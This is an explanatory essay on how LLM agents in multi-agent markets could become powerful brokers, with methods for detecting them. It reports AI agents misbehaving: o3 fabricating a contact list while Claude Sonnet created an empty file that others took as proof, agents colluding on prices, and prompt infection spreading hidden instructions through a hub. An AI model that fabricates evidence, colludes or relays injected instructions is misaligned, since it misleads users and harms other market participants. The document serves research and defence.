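Tomašev and colleagues present C as a useful service, but they also forecast that owners of the most capable agents could monopolise digital resources and spend the profits on still better agents. In experiments with LLM agents, CoffeeBench's only active roaster and Zhang and Shang's elected leaders profited from controlling access, but the researchers had created their positions. Goyal and Vega-Redondo's theory predicts that an agent could reach such a position on its own and profit from it, but none of these experiments shows an LLM agent doing so.

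How much a broker can overcharge depends mainly on how easily its customers can leave. In the earlier example, a broker could charge up to 3 credits per attempted match before its customers would do better alone. Suppose a match costs 0.5 credits to arrange and a rival offers the same service at cost. A customer expects to make *n* more attempts, and changing brokers costs it *s* credits once. The highest fee it will accept is then

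$$f_{\max} = \min\left(F_{\max},\; c + \frac{s}{n}\right)$$

where *c* is the cost of a match and *F* with subscript max is the old ceiling of 3. With ten more attempts to come, this gives:

| Customer's alternative | Highest fee | Amount above cost |
|---|---|---|
| No rival broker | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Rival broker, switching costs 15 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Rival broker, switching costs 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A network drawn from past messages leaves out any rival that nobody has used yet, so the broker would have the same centrality in all three rows. Ease of replacement therefore matters more than centrality alone. A hub has little room to exploit customers who can leave tomorrow. An agent may score very low on a network-wide measure of centrality and still be the only one that can approve payments to a particular supplier, which leaves that supplier with no alternative.

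Part of the switching cost is lost reputation, since a buyer's record of paying on time may exist only in its current broker's files. Tomašev and colleagues propose digital credentials that an agent can carry between brokers. A marketplace signs a statement about a completed trade, the agent stores it, and a new broker checks the signature. The agent would also have an identifier that works on any platform and isn't controlled by a central authority. In the table, cutting the switching cost from 15 to 2 lowers the highest fee from 2.0 to 0.7.

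Portable reputation could make a trusted issuer of credentials the next powerful intermediary, because a credential is only as reliable as its issuer. An agent could also show only its good credentials, or return under a new identity after cheating. Reid and colleagues add that if agents' reports about each other determine their scores, groups of agents can inflate or poison those scores, and no operator is responsible for the result.

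Competition between brokers has drawbacks too. If two brokers each serve half of C's customers, each knows less about where the robots are, and both may give worse summaries than C did. The brokers might also learn to keep their fees high, as sellers did in the pricing experiments.

An auction can allocate scarce resources, such as computing time, by a rule instead of at a hub's discretion. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same budget in a virtual currency and letting their agents bid. They use the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's standard of fairness, under which nobody should prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each, and one gets a beach hotel for 60 while the other gets a city hotel for 20. The result is fair by this standard if the first user would rather have the beach hotel and 40 credits than the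 city hotel and 80, and the second has the opposite preference.

Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding, as Tomašev and colleagues concede, and people without an agent are left out. An auction also needs an operator. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* presents the market of Qi and colleagues as proof that agents can coordinate without a central AI controller. No such controller decides who does what in that market, but some program still has to collect the bids and apply the rules, and whoever runs it can see every offer.

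### Filtering and distorting information

Suppose ten sellers offer the same work at 8, 9, 10 and so on up to 17 credits. A broker hides the three cheapest offers because those sellers pay it no commission. The buyer sees a best price of 11 instead of 8, and can't tell from the visible offers that any are missing. A broker that summarises offers could also distort them, for example by leaving out a rival seller's guarantee.

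Filtering can do harm even when the agent gains nothing from it. The Reviewer in Yang and colleagues' experiment blocked so many answers that its team solved fewer problems. False claims from central agents also spread further in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks. In debate experiments that Reid and colleagues cite, adding one persuasive adversary lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In all these cases, the researchers planted the agent or assigned its role. It is still a forecast that an LLM agent would become a broker without being asked and then filter information for its own profit.

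Agents can also mislead each other without a broker. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 incident in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a chat and files. OpenAI's o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

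No agent in the Village controlled what the others could read, so removing a hub would not have helped. The mix of models didn't prevent the mistake either. Reid and colleagues suggest recording who created each file and on what evidence, which would have exposed the mistake quickly. A broker's summaries could carry a similar record, but storing and checking the originals would take some of the time the summaries save.

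Buyers can limit a broker's filtering by contacting some sellers directly. If a buyer contacts two of the ten sellers, chosen at random, it has a 53% chance of finding at least one that the broker hid. With three contacts, the chance is 71%. This works only if the buyer can get a list of sellers from somewhere other than the broker.

Varied exposure also means missing some good matches. In the earlier search example, a buyer that bypassed the broker on one attempt in ten would lose an average of 0.3 credits per attempt, or about 6% of the expected surplus before the broker's fee. That loss seems worth accepting to keep a check on a broker that handles most of a buyer's business, but not if changing brokers is already easy.

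### Shifting a convention

Agents that trade with each other tend to settle on going prices, standard terms and a shared idea of what counts as a serious offer. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) points out that users authorise each bargain but not the terms that become standard across all of them. A central agent could influence those terms because it takes part in so many bargains. If the main broker for computing time quotes only by the hour, sellers that prefer to charge by the task may have to accept hourly pricing.

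In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested how such conventions form and how a minority can overturn them. In their naming game, a program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could usually see their last five games, but nobody told them they belonged to a larger population. With each of four models, populations of 24 agents choosing from ten names settled on a single name without a leader.

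All 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents that had only the names Q and M to choose from settled on M, even though agents with no memory chose the two about equally often. The bias came from how agents reacted to their histories. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents one by one before they interacted would have missed this bias. A population can therefore drift towards a convention without any influential agent causing it.

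To test the power of a minority, the researchers started with populations in which every agent used one name, then made some agents always use the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to change everyone else's choice. M was the stronger name, meaning that populations tended to choose it when they started afresh.

| Model | Agents in total | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
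|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold ranged from a single agent to two thirds of the population, which is no longer a minority. In comparable experiments with people, it was about 25%. But the lone Llama 3 agent was pushing its population towards a name that the model already favoured, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any push. The 2% figure is therefore as much a result of Q's fragility as of the committed agent's power. The models are also hard to compare, because the Llama 3 test used a larger population, a shorter memory and fewer runs.

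None of these agents was a hub, because pairing was random. In a population of 24, a committed agent is the partner in an average of one in every 23 games that another agent plays. In a star network, outer agents would play only with the hub, so after five games they would remember no other partner. One committed hub might therefore have the same effect as the five or more scattered agents needed in most of these tests. This is an inference from how often agents would meet, and Ashery and colleagues describe structured networks as a crucial next step.

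Most theoretical models treat a consensus as permanent once a group reaches it, although *The emergence of consensus* notes that real ones can change quickly after a small shock. If a convention does last, replacing the hub that introduced it may not undo it, because each agent has a reason to keep using the convention that everyone else uses.

Varying agents' partners would remove the hub's extra influence, but a committed minority could still impose its convention, as happened in the naming game even though all the pairings were random. More mixing can even spread a bad convention to groups that would otherwise never have encountered it. Keeping groups apart would contain the damage, but then they may misunderstand each other when they trade. Reid and colleagues give the example of an order for 18 units with the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on March 7, and the supplier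 reads it as 18 crates on July 3.

### When the hub fails

Suppose ten agents form a star, with one hub linked to the other nine. If the hub fails, none of the remaining nine agents can communicate with each other. If an outer agent fails instead, the remaining nine can all still communicate through the hub.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists such network effects among seven factors that can cause groups of agents to fail. The arithmetic is certain, but we know less about how LLM agents would respond to losing a hub. The quick recovery in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* is weak evidence, because that group never depended on its "hub". The outer agents of a star could recover if they knew each other's addresses and had permission to write to each other. If only the hub kept the address list, they might not know whom to contact.

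A hub that an attacker controls could do more damage than one that stops responding. An agent may read a message with hidden instructions, follow them and pass them on, which security researchers call prompt infection. An infected hub can reach all nine outer agents in one step, while an infected outer agent can reach the others only through the hub. Attackers are already trying to spread instructions this way. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook within 72 hours, but that figure doesn't show how many succeeded.

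Routes around the hub limit the damage. Linking one outer agent to all the others as a backup hub would add eight links to the original nine, and if the main hub failed, any two outer agents could still reach each other through at most one intermediary. Linking the nine outer agents in a ring instead would add nine links, but without the main hub some messages would take four steps, and each agent on the way could lose or change them. These extra routes would also let an attacker bypass a hub that screens out harmful messages.

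A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main hub. If two hubs are each down on 1% of days and fail independently, both will be down on 0.01% of days. If one malformed message can crash both, the figure could be as high as 1%. Using two different models reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

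### Who could step in?

Somebody must have the authority to impose these limits. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. A company that owns all the agents can replace a hub whenever it likes. Where several organisations share a marketplace, the operator can suspend an agent, or the organisations can do so by joint agreement. On the open internet, nobody has that power over every agent. Their report identifies who can act on each risk and where nobody can, but deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

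One proposed control is to tie each agent's identity to a named owner who answers for its setup and behavior. This would work well against a broker that overcharges or hides offers, because the harm can be traced to one agent, but badly against a convention that nobody chose. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that harm can come from many individually reasonable actions, in which case only the participants as a group can be held responsible. Hammond and colleagues call for work on who should be liable for harm that no single AI system caused.

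More boldly, Tomašev and colleagues want the law to treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as it treats a company. The owners could then no longer escape liability by blaming each other, but a court would have to decide which agents belonged to the group. In a star network, the owner of an outer agent might have to pay for something the hub did without the owner's knowledge.

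They also propose several layers of oversight. Programs would watch the market and freeze suspicious transactions, automated adjudicators would handle most disputes, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. This could stop a fast-moving failure, but a program that can freeze any account is itself a central agent, and traders can't replace it.

Baronchelli is more concerned about this kind of concentration, and rejects the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's idea that a single sovereign should keep order. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms, and would prefer powers to be divided among institutions, as in financial markets. On that principle, the company that runs an agent marketplace should not also judge complaints against it. But separate institutions may take weeks to agree on a response to something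 that agents did in seconds.

Baronchelli also asks whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. This test is more useful than asking who was at fault, because it still applies when no single agent is to blame. An overcharged customer might need a refund, and a seller shut out by a new convention might need the marketplace to accept more than one format.

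Hammond and colleagues put more weight on research. They argue that developers test AI systems in isolation even though these systems will soon have to deal with each other, and they call for ways to keep networks stable as they change, even when some agents are hostile. Their proposal is less concrete than the others, but hardly anyone has tested the limits above on LLM agents. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials, for example on a university's energy grid. Such a trial could run the same market with one broker, two brokers, and direct links between agents, then shut down a broker halfway through.

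Until such trials have results, companies have to protect themselves. For agents on the open internet, Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as a possible adversary and dealing only through trusted infrastructure. This is sensible for any one company, but if most companies do it, more of their agents' business will run through the few registries and platforms they all trust, and those will become harder to replace.

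## How can an emerging broker be detected?

A company can work around a powerful broker only if it knows that the broker exists. Designers who appoint a broker know where to find it. A broker that emerges on its own appears only as a pattern in the records, and a popular expert or an accident of turn order can leave much the same pattern. A researcher can separate these cases in six steps:

1. Record every message and trade with its time, sender and receiver, and note the order in which the harness calls the agents.
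2. Build a network from the record.
3. Measure who stands between whom, and what share of the brokered trade each agent handles.
4. Compare the results with a null model, a simulated baseline that shows how much concentration chance or the rules alone would produce.
5. Check whether one agent keeps its position throughout a run, and whether the same agent takes it in other runs.
6. Remove or replace the suspected broker and measure what the other agents lose.

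### From a log to a suspect

Zhang and Shang kept an append-only log of their simulated worlds, to which the program could add entries but never change them. They counted a promise or a loan as an economic relation only if it had some consequence in the recorded events. The same rule suits brokers, so an agent's announcement that it will find a buyer should count as brokering only if a trade follows.

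Message times matter because a broker has to receive information before passing it on. If agent 3 wrote to a buyer at 2:00 and first heard from the seller at 3:00, that message can't have passed on the seller's offer. A network without times would still show a chain from the seller through agent 3 to the buyer. A researcher should count only chains that run forward in time, and read a sample to check that the second message contains information from the first.

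Many brokerage measures also treat a link as simply present or absent, which forces the researcher to decide how much trade makes a link. Zádor and colleagues avoid this cut-off. They count agent *r* as a broker between *q* and *s* if

$$\frac{1}{Z_{qr}}+\frac{1}{Z_{rs}}<\frac{1}{Z_{qs}}$$

where *Z* is the amount that flows from one agent to the other. A large flow counts as a short distance, so *r* is a broker if the route through it is shorter than the direct one. If 40 hours of computing time go from *q* to *r* and another 40 from *r* to *s*, then *r* qualifies as long as *q* sells *s* fewer than 20 hours directly. The rule doesn't check that *r* sold the same hours it had bought, and circular trades would inflate the flows.

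Suppose this work produces a list of 400 brokered trades among ten agents. Agent 3 handled 60% of them, agent 7 handled 20%, and the other eight handled 2.5% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure how concentrated a market is, adds up the squared percentage shares:

$$60^2+20^2+8\times 2.5^2=4{,}050$$

The index would be 1,000 if all shares were equal and 10,000 if there were a single broker. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized brokers that would produce the same concentration, here about 2.5.

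The index depends on what counts as one agent. If the same company owns agents 3 and 7, treating them as one raises the index to 6,450. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced 40 bidding identities in Ethereum blockchain auctions to 23 operators. Counting operators instead of identities made the index about three and a half times as high.

An index calculated over a whole run can also hide a series of short monopolies. If each of the ten agents handled all brokered trade for a tenth of the run, this index would be 1,000, the same as if they had shared the trade equally throughout. Calculating the index for shorter periods as well can reveal these monopolies.

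### How much concentration would chance produce?

For *MoltGraph* (2026), Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu collected 30 days of time-stamped data from Moltbook and linked agents that took part in the same burst of comments or votes. The top 1% of agents held 12.34% of the links but 45.76% of the betweenness, which measures how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others. Mukherjee and colleagues see this as a sign that a small set of agents occupies the connecting positions.

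However, betweenness is usually more unequal than the number of links. In a star of ten agents, the centre has half of all link ends and all of the betweenness. The gap on Moltbook might therefore be no larger than its uneven distribution of links would produce, which a null model can test.

The simplest null model for the ten-agent example gives each brokered trade to a random agent. With *T* trades, the average index is

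$$1{,}000+\frac{9{,}000}{T}$$

which is 1,023 for 400 trades. Even with 40 trades, the smallest number that could produce these exact shares, it would be only 1,225. Agent 3's lead is not luck.

That baseline is too easy to exceed, though, because nobody expects all agents to be equally active. Suppose agent 3 sends half of all messages and the others send equal shares of the rest. If brokerage simply followed activity, the index would be about 2,800. The observed index of 4,050 is higher, but agent 3's activity alone would account for more than half of the excess over 1,000.

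For a whole network, a researcher can shuffle the links while keeping each agent's number of links, as Hou and Ji did for Moltbook. They then express each result as

$$z=\frac{x_{\text{obs}}-\mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}$$

where *x* is the observed value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the shuffled networks. The share of agents in the largest connected group closely matched the shuffled networks, so the numbers of links already explained it. Clustering was well above the null model and needed another explanation.

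A single null model may also be unable to test the quantity of interest. *Needles in a haystack* (2025) looks for insider trading in a network of 4,650 nodes and compares it with two baselines. It counts 23 "multi-firm insiders", against an average of 0.59 in one baseline and 3.95 in the other, so the count looks unusually high against both. But shuffling could not change the size of the largest connected group, which was 40 in every shuffled version, so the comparison could not show whether 40 was unusual.

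In a simulation, the most useful baseline is probably the same market with the agents replaced by a program that picks at random from the options they had. The directory, turn order and fees stay the same, so any concentration in the baseline comes from the market's rules.

### Running the market again

An agent is a broker only if its lead lasts. The bursts of activity on posts that Mukherjee and colleagues detected lasted about four minutes on average, which is far too short to count as a role. Suppose instead that agent 3 leads in all eight successive blocks of 50 trades. Its lead lasts, but it may owe that lead to something in the setup. The researcher can check by restarting the market 20 times and recording the leader's starting position each time.

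| Leader in different runs | Lead within a run | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same starting position | Lasts | Turn order, the prompt or another built-in advantage |
| Always the same starting position | Fades | A head start, such as being called first |
| Different starting positions | Lasts | Symmetry breaking |
| Different starting positions | Keeps changing | Chance or short bursts, so no role |

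Luck makes the first and third rows harder to tell apart than they look. If ten positions are equally likely to lead, each will lead twice on average in 20 runs, but there is an 11% chance that some position will lead at least six times and a 0.4% chance that one will lead at least eight times. Twenty runs can therefore reveal a strong bias but may miss a mild one.

If one position keeps winning, a researcher can look for the cause by reversing the order of turns. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, did this with teams of two weak agents and one strong one, which debated 798 multiple-choice questions for four rounds. The strong agent spoke either before both weak agents or after them. On questions where the weak and strong models had disagreed beforehand and the team chose one of their answers, it chose the strong agent's answer 80% of the time when that agent spoke first and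 59% when it spoke last. The models, questions and rules were the same, so turn order accounts for the 21-point difference. The strong agent still won most disagreements when it spoke last, so order was only part of its influence.

An agent's name can also affect its behaviour. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), "Agent 1" strongly preferred to defect, while "Agent 2" cooperated more often. The paper suggests that models treat the agent mentioned first as having higher status. An experimenter should therefore shuffle turn order, names and positions in the prompt separately. If the lead follows a name to a different agent, for example, the name is probably the cause.

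The sample size is the number of runs. Zhang and Shang's main comparison involved 18,349 model calls, but they treated it as 12 observations because there were 12 separate worlds. The elected leader controlled access to work in six of them. There are 400 ways to choose which worlds get that condition within the two model families, and a p-value of 0.025 means that only ten of them give a difference at least as large as the one observed. Treating each message as an independent observation would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

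### Taking the broker out

An agent's position in a network can suggest that others depend on it, but does not show that they do. To test this, an experimenter can save the state of the market and continue from there several times with the agent and several times without it, because language models give varying answers. The comparison should exclude the agent's own income. It should also include runs that remove an ordinary agent instead, since losing any trading partner may hurt the others.

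Suppose the other agents together earn 100 credits per round when everyone is present, 96 when an ordinary agent is removed and 70 when agent 3 is removed. They clearly relied on agent 3. If their earnings are back at 96 ten rounds later, agent 3 was easy to replace. If they earn more than 100 without agent 3, it was taking more than it contributed.

*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) points out that some pipelines stop running when an intermediate agent is deleted, whereas putting something else in its position is always possible. Replacing a suspected broker with a fresh copy of the same model, with no memory, shows how much its accumulated contacts and knowledge were worth. Replacing it with a simple program that forwards everything unchanged shows whether its judgement mattered. If the program does just as well, the other agents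 needed only the connection the broker provided.

Removing one agent at a time also understates the importance of agents that can replace each other, as Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, explain. Suppose the other agents earn 100 credits if agent 3, agent 7 or both are present, and 40 if neither is. Removing either one costs nothing, but removing both costs 60. The Shapley value handles this by averaging what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join:

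$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here *n* is the number of agents, *S* is any group without agent *i*, and *v* is what a group achieves. Whichever of the two brokers joins first adds 60 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 30.

Calculating exact Shapley values takes a lot of computation because ten agents can form 1,023 different groups. Jiang and colleagues instead estimate the values from a single log by having a language model trace which statements support the final answer. In 50 medical cases with three agents, their ranking agreed better with the exact values than a ranking based on removing one agent at a time (0.81 against 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the three agents worked separately, so none of them was a broker.

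One of their worked examples contains a relay. Agent B finds evidence, agent C rewrites it and agent E produces the answer. C gets no credit if E can use B's original. By the same method, the three would share the credit equally if E could see only C's version. The score therefore depends on whether E could get the evidence without going through C, which is what matters for a broker. But Jiang and colleagues also found agents that contributed little content and could still make the whole system fail, so a low score doesn't rule out that an agent is a gatekeeper.

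An experimenter can also leave the broker in place and change what reaches it. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) changed a neighbour's stated opinion and measured how far an agent's own opinion moved. Across five models, the agent's opinion moved by 15% to 43% of the change. In a market, the experimenter could raise the seller's price by one credit in the messages to agent 3 and measure how far the buyers' bids move. This test has to be run in the market itself, because Yang found that the models that responded most to a single neighbour were generally those whose groups were least likely to reach agreement.

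### Coordination without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops a test that needs only a record of what agents did. Groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents guessed numbers from 0 to 50 that had to add up to a hidden target. They couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

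Suppose the target is 243. If all ten agents guess 25, the total is 250, and if they all guess 24, it is 240. They can't reach the target by all making the same guess, so some have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had only the instructions for the game. In the second, each also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer in Berlin. In the third, they had personas and a prompt to think about what the others might guess.

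The test looks for synergy, which is information that several agents provide only in combination. Imagine a bet that you win if two coins land differently. Neither coin alone tells you whether you have won, but together they settle it. One of Riedl's measures is

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

*V* is the group's error in a round, and *X* is how far agent *k*'s guess was from an equal share of the target. *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *S* is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than all the separate guesses do when their contributions are summed. Other measures cover pairs and trios of agents.

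Riedl compared the scores with those from data shuffled in two ways. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes any lasting differences between the agents. Rearranging blocks of rounds keeps those differences but disrupts the agents' coordination over time.

All three conditions showed synergy overall. About a third of the groups individually passed the test on the measure for pairs. Only 3.5% passed on *S* at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce, although the combined result was highly significant. *S* therefore can't be used to tell whether a particular group is coordinating.

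The behaviour of trios reliably predicted the group's error only in the third condition, where the agents also differed most consistently from each other. However, their prompt included instructions to consider what roles others might be playing and to complement the group, so these differences did not arise spontaneously. The success rate was about the same in all three conditions.

The results also depend on technical choices. Riedl normally sorted guesses into two categories. With three categories, the third condition was the only one to fail the pair test against one baseline, but the only one to pass it against another.

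The game could not produce a broker, because all information came from the experimenter. The method might also miss a broker in a market. If agent 3 passes on a price unchanged, the original message and the copy contain the same information, which is redundancy, the opposite of synergy. A high score would justify looking at a group more closely, but a low score would not rule out a broker.

### Screening prices for collusion

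A collusion screen checks for price patterns that are more likely if sellers coordinate than if they compete. One common type, the variance screen, checks for unusually steady prices, because cartels often avoid price changes that members could mistake for cheating. Steady prices are weak evidence of collusion among LLM agents. A variance screen would flag the Gemini sellers in Lee's study whose prices stayed at 3.00, even though they earned less than they would have by competing.

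The response to a change in costs can reveal more. If the cost of a unit in Fish and colleagues' two-seller game rises from 1 to 1.20, the benchmark prices change as follows:

| | Cost of 1.00 | Cost of 1.20 | Share of the increase passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.65 | 89% |
| Monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.98 | 29% |

Sellers that barely react to a clear rise in costs therefore deserve a closer look. But the size of the gap depends on the demand formula, and a language model may miss a new cost just because it appears deep in a long prompt.

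To find a price-setter, a researcher has to know whose changes come first. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this in markets with two or three LLM sellers over 300 rounds. They used Granger causality, which measures whether seller A's past prices improve a forecast of seller B's next price beyond what B's own past prices can do:

$$p_{B,t}=a+\sum_{l=1}^{L} b_l\,p_{B,t-l}+\sum_{l=1}^{L} g_l\,p_{A,t-l}+e_t$$

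*L* is the number of past rounds used in the forecast, at most five. If the coefficients *g* are jointly different from zero, A's prices statistically lead B's.

With three sellers there are six ordered pairs to test. If no seller followed another, six independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 26% chance of finding at least one false leader. Ten sellers would require 90 tests and yield 4.5 false positives on average, so a larger market needs a stricter threshold. Testing sellers in pairs can also mislead. If B copies A after one round and C copies A after two, B's prices will help predict C's even though C never looks at B. Adding A's past prices to the forecast for C would correct this. A seller that follows a rival may simply be competing, so identifying a leader doesn't show collusion.

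*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) considers a proposal to audit every seller's pricing data for calibrated regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by consistently replacing each price it charged with a better one. In the two-seller game, each seller's regret is 7.3 per round if both charge the monopoly price and zero if both charge the competitive price. Failing the audit would itself be a violation, so the authority would not have to prove an agreement. But sellers that are merely bad at pricing would also fail, such as the GPT sellers in Lee's markets that charged far more than a monopolist would.

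An audit of one seller at a time also can't show whether two sellers' decisions are connected. Xu, Wu and colleagues compared agents in pairs. They gave each of 20 models three different prompts and had the resulting 60 agents bid in simulated auctions. They removed the variation in bids that each order's public features could explain and correlated the rest. Pairs of agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, and pairs on different models averaged almost exactly zero.

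The agents never communicated, so a screen that treats any correlation as a sign of contact would wrongly flag users of the same model. The correlation doubled to 0.110 when the researchers accounted for only two of the six features, so some apparent coordination may be a shared reaction to a feature the auditor left out.

In practice, the problem would be choosing a threshold. A correlation of 0.053 is too small to detect in one pair over 200 rounds, because the correlation between unrelated agents typically differs from zero by about 0.07. On Ethereum, bids often move together for legitimate reasons, so even a large correlation may be innocent. Xu, Wu and colleagues estimate that a screen there would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to wrongly flag only 5% of honest pairs. A longer record would not lower that threshold.

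### False alarms and missed brokers

A popular expert can pass most tests for a broker. If nine agents ask agent 5 for technical advice and rarely talk to each other, agent 5 has the most links and the highest betweenness, and the others do worse when it is removed. But it may answer only from its own knowledge and pass no information between them. To check, an experimenter could tell one of the nine a harmless, distinctive fact, such as "a seller has 37 spare hours on Tuesday", and see whether the fact reaches the others through agent 5.

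Adding more centrality scores doesn't solve this problem. In Price and colleagues' Moltbook data, five of the 20 agents that attracted the most attention from active commenters were also in the top 20 for PageRank. Both scores depend on incoming comments, so this overlap adds little independent evidence.

Copies of one model can look coordinated before they have interacted. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), groups of 16 agents searched a grid for the best location. In 480 games, 7,677 of 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the grid. Compared with a null model that assumed random first choices, this would have looked like nearly perfect coordination.

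This sameness can also hide a real effect of the network's shape. The agents spent the first rounds moving away from the centre, and the shape seemed to make no difference to their results. But when the researchers told agents to choose their first location at random, groups with shorter paths between members did better.

Varying the starting point can distinguish agents' influence on each other from habits they share. Yang had groups discuss questions such as how much of the Earth is covered by water, with opening estimates that were far too low or far too high. Qwen agents ended near the correct 71% either way, so their agreement came from the model. DeepSeek agents ended near the average of their opening estimates, as they would if they were influencing each other. The results are harder to interpret for prices, because competition can also drive sellers to the same price from any starting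 point.

Brokers go undetected mainly because records are incomplete. If a log captures 80% of messages at random, it will contain both messages in a relay only 64% of the time. Public data can be much less complete. Mukherjee and colleagues' whole Moltbook dataset has 101,500 comments, yet they list a single post with 126,454, including replies. On a platform where a single reply often creates a link, a few missing comments can hide a real broker or make an ordinary agent look like one.

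Some activity never reaches the log. Two agents may read the same company database, or their owners may talk to each other. A researcher can look for signs of this by checking whether the logged messages account for what each agent knows. If a buyer's bids keep following a seller's private price and no logged message carried that price to the buyer, the network built from the log is missing a route, and any ranking of its brokers may be wrong.
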